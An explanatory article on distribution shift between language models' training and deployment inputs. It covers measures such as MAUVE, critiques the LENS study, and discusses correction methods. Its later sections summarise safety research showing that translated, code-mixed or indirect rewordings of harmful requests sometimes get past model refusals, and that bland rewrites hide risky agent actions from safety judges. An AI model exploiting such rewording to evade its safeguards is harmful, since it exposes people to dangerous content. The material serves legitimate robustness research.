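# Distribution shift between training and deployment inputs in language models, and how to correct behaviour on them

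## What distribution shift means for a language model

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that developers train a model on and the inputs it receives in use. In statistics, a distribution records how likely each possible case is. A language model's inputs are texts, such as a question, a pasted contract, or a forty-turn conversation that ends with a request. A model can do well on texts like those in its training and badly on others, where it may ignore an instruction, invent a fact, or agree to a request that it normally refuses. Whoever runs the model has to find out where its inputs differ from the training data, whether its answers are worse there, and what to do about it.

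### What goes into the model, and when

Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend. Deployment begins when people outside the development team start sending the model their own inputs. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay fixed from then until the developer releases a new version.

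Most developers keep their training data private. The Allen Institute for AI published the data behind its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it stage by stage. The pretraining mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. The team kept only English documents and took no web pages from after 31 December 2024. It also chose not to add collections of question-and-answer pairs or chat transcripts until midtraining, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens. A further stage of long documents then extended the model's maximum input to about 65,000 tokens.

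Post-training for Olmo 3 Instruct, the version meant for ordinary chat, has three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce example responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one better than the other. Reinforcement learning rewards responses that pass a check. The team included examples of function calling (the model asking another program to do something) in the first step and conversations of several turns in the second. A user's message therefore looks much more like the small amount of data used in post-training than like the trillions of tokens before it.

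### A change in the inputs or in the right answer

Let x be an input, meaning everything the model receives before it writes an answer. P(x) is the probability of x among training inputs, and Q(x) is its probability among deployment inputs. Distribution shift means that P(x) ≠ Q(x) for some inputs. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses the same letters for the user prompts in the training data and those that arrive after release.

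That definition leaves open whether the right answers change as well. Write y for the right answer and P(y|x) for the probability that y is right given the input x. In covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), the inputs change but the rule that links them to answers does not, so P(x) ≠ Q(x) but P(y|x) = Q(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the program has never had to recognise one. In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. The chapter's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States, so a translation system that picks the right word in one region picks the wrong one in another.

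Terms for distribution shift are used loosely, so it helps to check what an author means by them. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in the inputs over time and "pure covariate drift" only for cases where the correct answer for each input stays the same.

Comparing old prompts with new ones can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in the correct answers to the same inputs. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every label flips, so that cats become dogs. The pictures alone can't reveal this change. Similarly, "Who is the prime minister?" reads the same before and after an election, so someone has to check the model's answers to find out whether they are still correct.

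Whether a shift changes the input or the right answer also depends on what x includes. Suppose a company tells its assistant to reply in one sentence. If x is only the customer's question, the instruction changes the right answer to the same question, but if x includes the instruction, the input itself has changed. Here x always means the whole input, including instructions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats the scoring rule as part of the distribution for language models. That seems right in practice, because a model tuned to a test that rewards terse answers faces a new task when readers want an explanation, even if the questions are identical.

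The standard statistical remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by Q(x)/P(x), so that cases common in use but rare in training count for more. This fails where P(x) = 0, because the weight would have to be infinite and there is no example to attach it to. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift, the change in the right answer, also becomes ill-defined when training and deployment cover different inputs, and it proposes a definition that avoids this problem. Text inputs normally do differ in this way, since almost no long prompt appears word for word in the training data. Comparing P with Q therefore requires judging which prompts are similar enough to count as the same kind.

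Deploying a model also changes Q. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay and borrowers in sneakers default. Once the lender uses this finding to decide on loans, applicants change their shoes. Users of an assistant likewise learn what works and change how they write.

### Unlike which training data?

An input is in-distribution if it is like the training inputs and out-of-distribution if it is not. For a classifier trained on one labelled collection of photographs, anyone with the collection can check which an input is. This is harder to check for a model pretrained on much of the web. The survey *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the corpora are so large that it is hard to say what they leave out.

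Image researchers have met the same problem. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that a popular robustness test distorts pictures with blur and compression artefacts, which are very common in images scraped from the web. High scores may therefore reflect only exposure to these distortions during training, so they designed six stranger ones. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan (2024) instead selected training images that differ strictly in style from the test images, and concluded that web-scale training creates only an illusion of generalisation.

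One way to be certain that a test input is new to a language model is to train a small model from scratch. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a model on machine-written children's stories, which should contain essentially no typos, and then adding typos to the test stories. The typos are new to that model, but it is only a toy model.

Even open training data may not settle whether a test problem is new to a full-sized model. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or a more general problem that covers it. They found at least one for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, both programming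 benchmarks. Developers do filter test items out of their training data, but no single filter that the team tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The team found no semantic duplicates for MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, so some tests may well be as new as they look. But a claim that a model has never seen a problem needs evidence, which outsiders can seldom get.

The same prompt can be in-distribution for one stage of training and out-of-distribution for another, so it helps to name the stage. A request to call a function is unlike nearly all of Olmo 3's pretraining text but resembles part of its post-training data. A page from an old physics paper resembles part of the pretraining text but is unlike nearly all of the post-training data. Seegmiller and Preum explicitly define shift relative to the prompts used in instruction fine-tuning, the step that trains a model on example requests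 and responses.

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, likewise call a dataset in-distribution if they optimised their model on it. Their out-of-distribution sets are other datasets on which the model performs poorly, most of them chosen for low similarity to the first. They acknowledge that these sets may contain inputs that are hard rather than unfamiliar, and that some of the data may have been included in the models' pretraining. The same caution applies to most results in this field, because a drop in accuracy on a new dataset is not enough by itself to tell whether the inputs were unfamiliar or just difficult.

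### How deployment inputs differ

A deployed model's inputs can depart from its post-training data in several ways, often at once.

- The period changes. Training data ends and use goes on. The end date can even vary within one model: for Olmo 3 it is March 2023 for Wikipedia and December 2024 for the web. Habits change along with facts. Seegmiller and Preum read pairs of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024, and found the later prompts longer and fuller of formatting demands.
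- So does the user population. In the same collection, people who sent many prompts a day tended to reuse templates, as if the model were a step in their work. Occasional users ranged more widely.
- Language and wording vary with place, schooling and haste. Some people write in a second language, or mix two. Filters catch this imperfectly: Seegmiller and Preum restricted their data to English, yet one of the representative prompts they print from Paris is in French.
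- Conversations get long. By the fortieth turn the input contains everything said so far, including the model's own earlier mistakes. WildChat has such conversations, but the study used only the first message of each conversation and the reply to it, so its results say nothing about length.
- Attached tools add text that no person wrote, such as search results, database rows and error messages. Ettinger and colleagues built function-calling data for this purpose, but a new tool may return something in a format that matches none of it.
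- The deployer, the organisation that builds a product on the model, supplies standing instructions, commonly called a system prompt. These sit in front of every user's message and may run to many pages of rules that the model's developer never saw.

When a bank in Lyon connects an assistant to its account database and puts its own rules before the conversation, it changes nearly everything on this list before the first customer types anything. Published measurements cover the list unevenly. Seegmiller and Preum found measurable shift across periods, user groups and places, but their data doesn't cover tools or deployers' instructions.

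### One request, and where to correct it

Suppose a passenger writes "flght cancelled what do i get" to an airline's assistant. The airline's software puts its standing instructions before the message, adds any earlier turns, perhaps looks up the booking, and passes everything to the model. The model writes a paragraph of general travel advice, even though the instructions contain the exact compensation rule, and the software sends it to the passenger.

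The airline could have used prompt rewriting, in which a language model first turns the message into something like "My flight has been cancelled. What compensation am I entitled to?" and the main model answers that version. O'Brien and colleagues tried the idea on text classifiers, which assign a label such as "positive" or "toxic". A language model rewrote each input to resemble examples from the training set, and the classifier's final label combined its predictions for the original and four rewrites. In the notation above, rewriting moves an input that is common under Q towards inputs that are common under P, without changing the classifier's weights. The danger is that rewriting may slightly change the question.

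The airline could also revise the draft before sending it. This is self-correction, which *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) divides into an initial response, feedback and refinement. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) assigns these steps to a language model, a critic and a refiner, though one model may fill all three roles. The source of the feedback matters a great deal. With a retrieved copy of the compensation rules, the critic can check the draft against them. If the model has only its own draft and the original input, the procedure is called intrinsic self-correction. Critique and revision is a similar method in which the model states what is wrong with the draft, typically judging it against a constitution (a written list of principles), and then writes a new version.

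Training is the slowest repair. The developer collects failures like this one and adjusts the weights, which in effect makes P include hurried, misspelt messages. Pan and colleagues list several possible obstacles: the weights may belong to someone else, feedback may not be available during training, and it has to be in a form that training can optimise, such as a numerical score. They also describe correction during generation, for example by ranking candidate answers as they emerge. Their scheme covers changes to the output or the model, but not rewriting the input.

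Whatever the point of correction, a step that can repair a bad answer can also spoil a good one. The fix rate is the share of wrong or unacceptable answers that a method makes right. The break rate is the share of right or acceptable answers that it makes wrong. If a is the share of answers that were right beforehand, f the fix rate and b the break rate, then

change in accuracy = f(1 − a) − ba.

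If a model is right 80% of the time, a method that fixes 30% of its errors and breaks 10% of its correct answers makes it worse, because accuracy gains 6 percentage points and loses 8. A method improves accuracy only if f/b exceeds a/(1 − a), where f is the share of errors it fixes, b is the share of correct answers it breaks, and a is the model's original accuracy. This threshold is 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so for a given f, a more accurate model can tolerate a smaller b. O'Brien and colleagues saw both net gains and a net loss in one sentiment experiment. Rewriting produced far more new corrections than new mistakes for positive and neutral texts, but slightly more mistakes than corrections for negative ones.

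A gate is a rule that decides whether to apply a correction step to a given input or answer. O'Brien and colleagues based their gate on the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible labels. They rewrote the input if the entropy reached a threshold set using labelled in-distribution data, and otherwise kept the first prediction. This cut the share of inputs that needed rewriting by 57.74% on average, and accuracy still improved. A good gate leaves answers that were already right unchanged, so it can make a correction method useful even when applying that method to every input would do harm.

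All of this requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For open-ended text, researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers. Seegmiller and Preum, for example, had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare pairs of responses. Judges make mistakes, at rates that depend on the task. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the equivalent or exact duplicates but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs that overlapped only partially. Such errors affect fix and break rates. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer the first time and passes it the second, the method is credited with a fix it did not make.

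## Measuring how far user prompts have moved and what it costs

To measure distribution shift, a team draws one sample of prompts from the training data and another from deployment, then computes how much the two differ. Exact matches between prompts are rare, so the team compares coarser properties, such as the prompts' content, their wording, or how well a model predicts them. Seegmiller and Preum used two measures based on content (MAUVE and the Δ-score), one on wording (BLEU) and one on prediction (perplexity).

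### Comparing prompts by content

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. Seegmiller and Preum embedded each prompt by averaging the final-layer activations of the model under test. Each prompt is then a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the two samples form sets of points that may overlap.

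Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced the best-known way of comparing such clouds, originally to find out how closely machine-written text resembles human text. Their procedure pools the points from both samples and sorts them into clusters of near neighbours. Let p be the share of training prompts in each cluster and q the share of deployment prompts. The procedure blends the two, r = λp + (1 − λ)q, and for each λ between 0 and 1 computes a pair of coordinates:

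exp(−s·KL(p‖r)) and exp(−s·KL(q‖r)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p·log(p/r) over all clusters. It is zero when p and r are identical and grows as p puts more weight on clusters where r has little. The constant s sets the scale. As λ varies, the pairs trace a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score is 1 when the two samples have identical cluster shares and close to 0 when they hardly overlap.

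Suppose 80% of an airline's training prompts fall into a cluster about refunds and 20% into one about baggage, while its deployment prompts split evenly. At λ = 0.5 the blend is 65% and 35%, and the divergences are about 0.054 and 0.047. With s = 5 the point on the curve is (0.76, 0.79), but with s = 1 the same prompts give (0.95, 0.95). For this reason Pillutla and colleagues advise comparing MAUVE scores computed with identical settings, and attach little meaning to a score by itself. They also recommend at least a few thousand texts on each side, because smaller samples give scores that are too high and less stable. Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000 on each side.

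MAUVE also discards everything that distinguishes prompts within a cluster. Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*, prove that the KL divergence between cluster shares can never exceed the divergence between the full distributions of texts, so clustering can only understate a difference. To find out what it hides, they took 5,000 human-written web articles and altered half of them. Shuffling the words or deleting all common function words changed the scores a great deal. Cutting the texts to a third of their length changed them less, and deleting every "a", "an" and "the" barely changed them. MAUVE might therefore barely change if a deployer's users started leaving these words out. The choice of embedding also matters. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results when short word sequences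 replace a language model's embeddings.

The Δ-score starts from statistical depth, a measure of how central a point is in a cloud. Seegmiller and Preum had proposed it for text embeddings in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings* (2023). Take a random training prompt X and a random deployment prompt Y, and compute how central each is among the training prompts. Then

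Δ(P, Q) = Pr[depth of X ≤ depth of Y].

If the two samples come from the same distribution, Y is more central about half the time and the score is 0.5. A lower score means deployment prompts tend to be less central. The score is easy to interpret, but it reduces each prompt to one number, its centrality. If half the deployment prompts were extremely typical of the training data and half extremely atypical, the score would still be 0.5.

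### Comparing prompts by prediction and by wording

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each token, so a model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity hardly separated Seegmiller and Preum's shifted samples from random ones, even though a model fine-tuned on training prompts should in principle predict unfamiliar deployment prompts less well. They suspect this is because the model was also pretrained on trillions of tokens, so a prompt unlike anything in post-training may still resemble plenty of web text.

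The paper's reported average perplexities run from 0.0075 to 0.0186, but perplexity can't be below 1 because no token can have a probability above 1. The figures must be some other quantity, perhaps perplexity after a rescaling that the paper doesn't describe, so they are best left out of any conclusion.

N-gram overlap counts the runs of words that two collections share. Seegmiller and Preum used BLEU, a machine translation score that combines the overlap for runs of one to four words and applies a penalty for differences in length. N-gram overlap picks up changes in vocabulary and phrasing that clusters of embeddings can miss. But "flght cancelled what do i get" and "What compensation am I owed for my cancelled flight?" have very little overlap, even though both passengers want the same thing.

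### Why a random split is needed

Two random samples from the same collection of prompts do not get a perfect similarity score. Seegmiller and Preum drew 72 such pairs from all their English prompts and got an average MAUVE of 0.96 and an average BLEU of 0.57. The BLEU of 0.49 they found between user groups is only 0.08 below this random baseline, so comparing it with 1 would make the shift look much larger than it is. The baseline has to use the same sample size, embedding model and settings as the comparison.

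A random split of prompts has a weakness because it puts the same people on both sides. If one person sends two thousand variations on a template, a random split spreads them evenly and the samples look alike, but a split by month or place may put nearly all of them on one side. The score then reflects that one user's habits. Splitting the users at random, instead of the prompts, gives a second baseline that shows how much difference comes from having different people on each side.

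### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum call their method LENS, for LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift. They began with WildChat and kept 479,000 distinct opening prompts that a classifier had labelled English, each with the OpenAI model's first reply. They then built 192 settings, each with training and test prompts from different parts of the data.

- Time (64 settings). They sorted the prompts by date and cut them into 12 equal parts, which they call months. A typical setting trains on months 0 to 2 and tests on month 5.
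- User group (56 settings). Treating each anonymised IP address as one user, they sorted users by when they first appeared and by how many prompts they sent a day. Eight of the nine combinations had enough data.
- Place (72 settings). These pair up California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Krasnodar Krai, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

The settings draw on 27 training sets. Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion weights (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set, producing 81 models. They trained each model once through 10,000 prompts and replies, or 5,000 for the places. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The 27 sets hold about 225,000 examples in total. The paper's figure of 4.68 million training prompts is higher because it counts the same data again for every setting.

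To find out what the shift cost, they compared each shifted model with an "oracle", a model fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts but not on the test prompts themselves. If the test prompts come from Tokyo, the oracle learned from other Tokyo prompts and the shifted model from, say, Michigan's. Both models answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The loss rate is the share of these comparisons that the oracle won. Averaged over the three base models, the results were:

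| What differs between training and test prompts | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

MAUVE, the Δ-score and BLEU all rank the shifts in the same order, with the largest across places, then time, then user groups. This agreement is fairly good evidence that the shifts exist, whatever their exact size. Model size made little difference to how often the models lost. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost slightly more often than the 7-billion one across time and user groups, and slightly less often across places.

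### What a 73% loss means

In their abstract, Seegmiller and Preum describe "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the shifted models lost to the oracle, averaged over all settings, not a 73% fall in quality. If the oracle's answer were always very slightly better, the loss rate would be 100%, but users might not notice any difference. Measuring a fall in quality would require scoring each answer on its own, for example on whether it was correct or whether the user could act on it.

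Even without any shift, a model would lose some comparisons, because two equally good models win about as often as they lose. In the time settings, 81% of the comparisons had a winner, so equal models would each have won about 41%. The models trained on older prompts won 37% and lost 44%, so they performed modestly worse. The difference can be larger over longer gaps. Qwen2.5-7B trained on months 0 to 3 won 30% of its comparisons on month 7 and lost 53%.

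### Does the measured shift explain the losses?

Seegmiller and Preum report that the loss rate rises with distribution shift. As the gap between training and test months widens, MAUVE falls and the loss rate rises. In the comparison between places, training on Tokyo's prompts and testing on California's gave an unusually high MAUVE of 0.54 and an unusually low loss rate of 77%.

Across the three kinds of split, however, the measured shift does not reliably predict the loss rate. User groups differ less than months do on every usable measure, yet their loss rate is about twice as high. User groups and places have almost the same loss rate, although their MAUVE scores are 0.61 and 0.05. The Tokyo-to-California setting has the same MAUVE score as the average time setting, but its loss rate is 77%, compared with 44%. Something other than measured shift must account for much of the difference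 in loss rates.

This is partly because of how the oracles were built. The oracle for a user group was trained only on that group's data, but the oracle for month 7 was trained on a random sample of months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its examples came from month 7. If its opponent was trained on months 0 to 3, half of the oracle's examples came from that same period. Two models with so much training data in common will give similar answers. The overlap also shrinks as the gap between the months widens, so the loss rate would rise with the gap even if each new month differed from the earlier ones by the same amount.

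WildChat's replies also changed over time, because they came from successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An oracle with access to later months therefore learned from newer models' replies, and some of its small advantage may come from better example answers rather than from the prompts.

Better example answers can't explain the losses across user groups and places, because every pair there was compared in both directions. A model with better answers would be a strong oracle for its own group, but it would also beat the other groups' oracles. The shifted models would then win a good share of the comparisons, but they won 1% or 2%. Either each model has a very large advantage on its own group's prompts, or something in the procedure favoured whichever model was acting as the oracle.

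If a few people supplied much of each group's data, they could produce an enormous home advantage. Removing repeated prompts leaves variations on a template in the data, and an oracle trained on fifty of a user's variations will do well on the fifty-first. This may have happened in Seegmiller and Preum's data, since both of the Pennsylvania prompts they print ask for a script about college sport, and both of the Massachusetts prompts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. Such an advantage would be real, but it would come from familiarity with particular individuals and would be weak evidence about how people in Pennsylvania write.

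Across the user-group settings, the loss rate was nearly the same whether two groups wrote alike or not, which is odd if the difference in their prompts caused the losses. MAUVE similarity averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.19, while the loss rate had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. With 100 test prompts per setting, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points.

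The paper's appendices give the same base models, number of examples and training settings for shifted models and oracles, and don't describe any difference in how they were trained. However, Seegmiller and Preum estimate two hours of computing per training run and 774 hours in total, which implies about 387 runs instead of 81. They may have trained separate oracles, or repeated many runs. The code could show what they did, but as of May 2026 their repository, *lens* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), contained only a note that the code was still to come.

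They also don't report whether they swapped the order of the two answers shown to GPT-4o, a usual precaution because model judges can favour one position. But a constant preference for one position alone is unlikely to be the cause, since the same judge gave a fairly even result in the time settings.

Language differences may also affect the comparison between places. The French prompt from Paris that passed the English filter was among the 10% of test prompts least typical of the training data, so such prompts may be rare. If they aren't, the very low MAUVE score between places partly reflects language. Some of the losses may too, because a model fine-tuned on English conversations could answer a French question in English. Recomputing the scores with a stricter language filter would show how much this matters.

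The missing control is a loss rate for random splits. Measuring it would require fine-tuning two models on separate random samples from one user group, labelling one of them the oracle, and comparing them on that group's prompts. If the labelled model won about half of the decided comparisons, the procedure would be sound. Repeating the test with different users in the training and test data would then separate a group's habits from those of its heaviest users. Until someone does this, the time result is believable and small, but the 87% and 88% figures are too large and too uniform to take as a measure of the harm from prompt shift.

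### How users change their prompts

LENS measures how far apart two sets of prompts are, but gives only a rough idea of what changed, based on 90 pairs that Seegmiller and Preum read themselves. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2025) examines the same WildChat conversations in more detail. It uses a fine-tuned language model to divide each of 211,414 requests into four parts: the task, the background material, any role the user gives the model ("act as a lawyer"), and the remaining words that connect these. A person labelled the first training examples and settled later cases where the fine-tuned model's labels differed from a larger model's. Where the labels matched, the team accepted the larger model's version without human review. Comparing only the remaining words shows how people phrase requests, separately from what they request.

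To follow individual users, Zhu and colleagues selected 2,092 who had started at least ten conversations over more than two weeks. In a first conversation, the typical request was a bare instruction. By the twentieth, bare instructions were much less common, and users more often supplied background or combined several requests. Users also settled into habits, with each new request resembling their previous one more closely over time. This resemblance was much weaker when they shuffled the order of each user's requests. Like the random split in LENS, the shuffle provides a baseline for how much similarity would appear without any development over time.

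Users' phrasing also changed when the available models changed. Their expressions became less varied after GPT-4's November 2023 preview version arrived, including in messages to an older GPT-3.5 model that had not changed. Variety rose sharply around another change of models in March 2024. If a deployer's shift score jumps after a model upgrade, the jump may therefore reflect users' reaction to the upgrade.

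These findings make a split by time harder to interpret, because a later month contains newcomers, experienced users who now write differently, and people adjusting to a new model. One MAUVE score mixes all three. Following a fixed set of users separates the changes in experienced users' writing from the arrival of newcomers. Zhu and colleagues used the same source as LENS, so they can't confirm that people behave this way elsewhere. They also did not measure whether the answers got better or worse.

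### What this says about large general-purpose models

LENS is most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on a few thousand of its customers' prompts and then opens the service to different customers. The study gives that company reason to collect prompts from the new customers early, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

It is much less informative about a large assistant that millions of people use. Such a model has been post-trained on far more than 10,000 examples, from many kinds of user, so a new group's prompts are more likely to resemble some of them. The largest model in LENS had 14 billion weights, and the slight increase in losses from Qwen's 7-billion to its 14-billion version in two of the three splits is too small to extrapolate from. None of the 192 settings tests whether an existing assistant has become worse for its users. There is some evidence that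 old prompts remain informative about large models. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) used WildChat prompts two to three years old to predict how often recent OpenAI models misbehave. The predictions were within a factor of about three on average, but were much worse for tasks that involve tools.

A company that rents a large model usually can't train an oracle for comparison. It can compute MAUVE between last year's prompts and this month's, using a random split of the prompts as a baseline, and grade the model's answers to both samples. Lower grades on the new prompts would show that the model handles them worse, but the reason may be that they are harder.

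## Finding which behaviours fail on unfamiliar inputs

A tester can check whether a property of the input, such as its language, makes a model's answers worse by changing only that property and keeping the request the same. The task is no harder than before, so a worse answer suggests that the changed property is the cause. Natural drift in prompts can't isolate the cause because it changes many properties at once.

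### Changing one property at a time

Suppose the airline's instructions to its assistant promise €250 for any cancelled flight under 1,500 kilometres. A passenger writes, "You cancelled my flight from Lyon to Rome yesterday. What compensation am I entitled to?" The right answer is €250, and it stays €250 in each of these versions:

| Property changed | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Wording | "u cancelled lyon rome yesterday what do i get" |
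| Language | The same question in French |
| Position in the conversation | The same question after twenty turns about baggage and seats |
| Spread over turns | A question about compensation, then the cancellation, then the route, in separate messages |
| Tools | The original question, with a booking-lookup function that the model doesn't need |

One failure may be chance, so the test needs many requests. Suppose the tester sends each of 200 requests in both English and French, and the model gets 24 right only in English and 6 right only in French. If language made no difference, those 30 would split about evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 24 to 6 would turn up about once in 700 tries. This comparison is called McNemar's test. Sending the English version twice also helps, because a model can answer the same input differently on different runs, and some of the 30 changes may come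 from that.

The altered request must keep the meaning of the original. If the French version asks about a refund instead of compensation, the right answer changes, and the test no longer isolates the effect of the language. Someone who reads both languages should check the translation. Testing one change at a time can also miss failures that occur only when two changes are combined, as in misspelt French, so the tester should add the combinations that real users produce.

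### Why trained behaviour may not carry over

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the term "mismatched generalization" for one cause of such failures, in which a model can handle some kind of input but its safety training doesn't extend to it. Post-training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining, so a model may read French well but not behave in French as its developers trained it to behave in English. The paper is about safety, but the same thing could happen to any trained behaviour, including following a deployer's rules.

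The model may instead have learned a surface cue, a feature of the text that usually accompanied the right behaviour in training but isn't what made it right. For example, if the airline fine-tuned its assistant on old conversations, nearly all in English and nearly all containing the word "compensation", the model may have learned to quote the €250 rule whenever that word appears.

To tell these explanations apart, the tester should first make sure that the model understands the French question, for example by having it translate the question into English. If it can't, the problem is a plain lack of ability. If it can, the explanations make different predictions:

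- If the training didn't reach French, the model should fail on French questions with or without the French word for compensation. It should succeed on English questions that avoid the word.
- If the model relies on the word, it should fail on fluent English questions that avoid it. It should also quote €250 when somebody asks about pilots' compensation.

If coverage was the problem, adding French examples to the training data should fix the French failures, but it would not fix the mistake about pilots' pay. Both explanations can be true of one model, since learning a cue is one way that training can cover less than its developers intended. None of the studies below makes this whole comparison, so their results can support one explanation over the other without establishing it.

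### Safe behaviour under rewording

Safety tests commonly send a model a harmful request in plain English and record whether it helps. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on phrasing. They took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and prepared four more versions of each: a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with Chinese noun phrases, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They gave five models the same texts, using the setting that makes output least random. A Claude model judged whether each answer contained practically useful harmful content, and its labels agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 185. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew such an answer.

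| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question | At least one of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 25.1 |

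No single form was the most dangerous for every model. Of the 20 comparisons with the original wording, six were statistically significant, and in five of those the rewording made harmful answers rarer. In the sixth, GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, the answers to 24 requests went from safe to unsafe and two went the other way.

The last column, which is more worrying, shows that between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in some other form. Five attempts give a model more chances to fail than one, so Zhou and colleagues also sent the original wording five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No safe result became unsafe. They didn't run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest share of new failures. On average, a single form exposed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and three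 forms together exposed 85%.

Rewording also made the models refuse some harmless requests. When 250 safe prompts went through the same process, the models refused at least one new version of 6% to 18% of them after answering the original. These rates aren't strictly comparable with those for the harmful prompts, which cover different topics. Counting only refusals can be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often in Chinese than in English (58.6% against 71.4%), but it also gave harmful content only about half as often in Chinese. A limit of 256 tokens per answer may have cut some answers off before they reached anything harmful.

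The four rewrites are less varied than they look, because three were made using the same machine-translation method and only the indirect questions came from a language model. Zhou and colleagues report that, in three of the models, these questions alone produced new failures on 1.1% to 4.6% of requests. However, the judge found the harmful intent intact in only 82.4% of the indirect questions, compared with 92% to 94% of the other rewrites, so some of the low figures for indirect questions reflect milder requests.

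Only GPT-4o-mini clearly gave more harmful answers in Chinese. If safety training had failed to generalise to Chinese, the other models should have done so too. Failures went in both directions, which looks more like sensitivity to particular wording. But Chinese is probably well represented in the post-training of most of these models, so the study is a weak test of behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

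### Rewording that hides the danger

In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) tested whether models can tell from a record of the actions of an agent (a model that acts through tools) whether those actions were safe. Their procedure, ROME, starts with 100 unsafe records and rewrites each in three ways. The hidden-risk version describes the harmful step in bland technical language, the ambiguous-context version adds an innocent-sounding reason, and the shortcut version adds urgency or an appeal to authority. In one original record, a user who is leaving for a week asks the agent to save energy, and the agent turns off the front-door security camera. In the hidden-risk version, the agent puts the camera into "sleep mode" as part of an energy-saving protocol.

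Zhang and Zhu mixed each set of unsafe records with the same 100 safe ones. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. The hidden-risk versions lowered F1 for all six models in the main experiment, from 80.2 to 57.7 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 77.5 to 63.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other rewrites had mixed effects, and Claude scored higher on the shortcut versions (86.0) than on the originals. GPT-4o flagged a larger share of the safe records as unsafe (50%) than of the hidden-risk ones (28%).

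A model that relies on alarming vocabulary would behave like this, but ROME changes much more than vocabulary. Its rewrites altered between four and five turns on average, and nearly all of them changed both the user's and the agent's messages.

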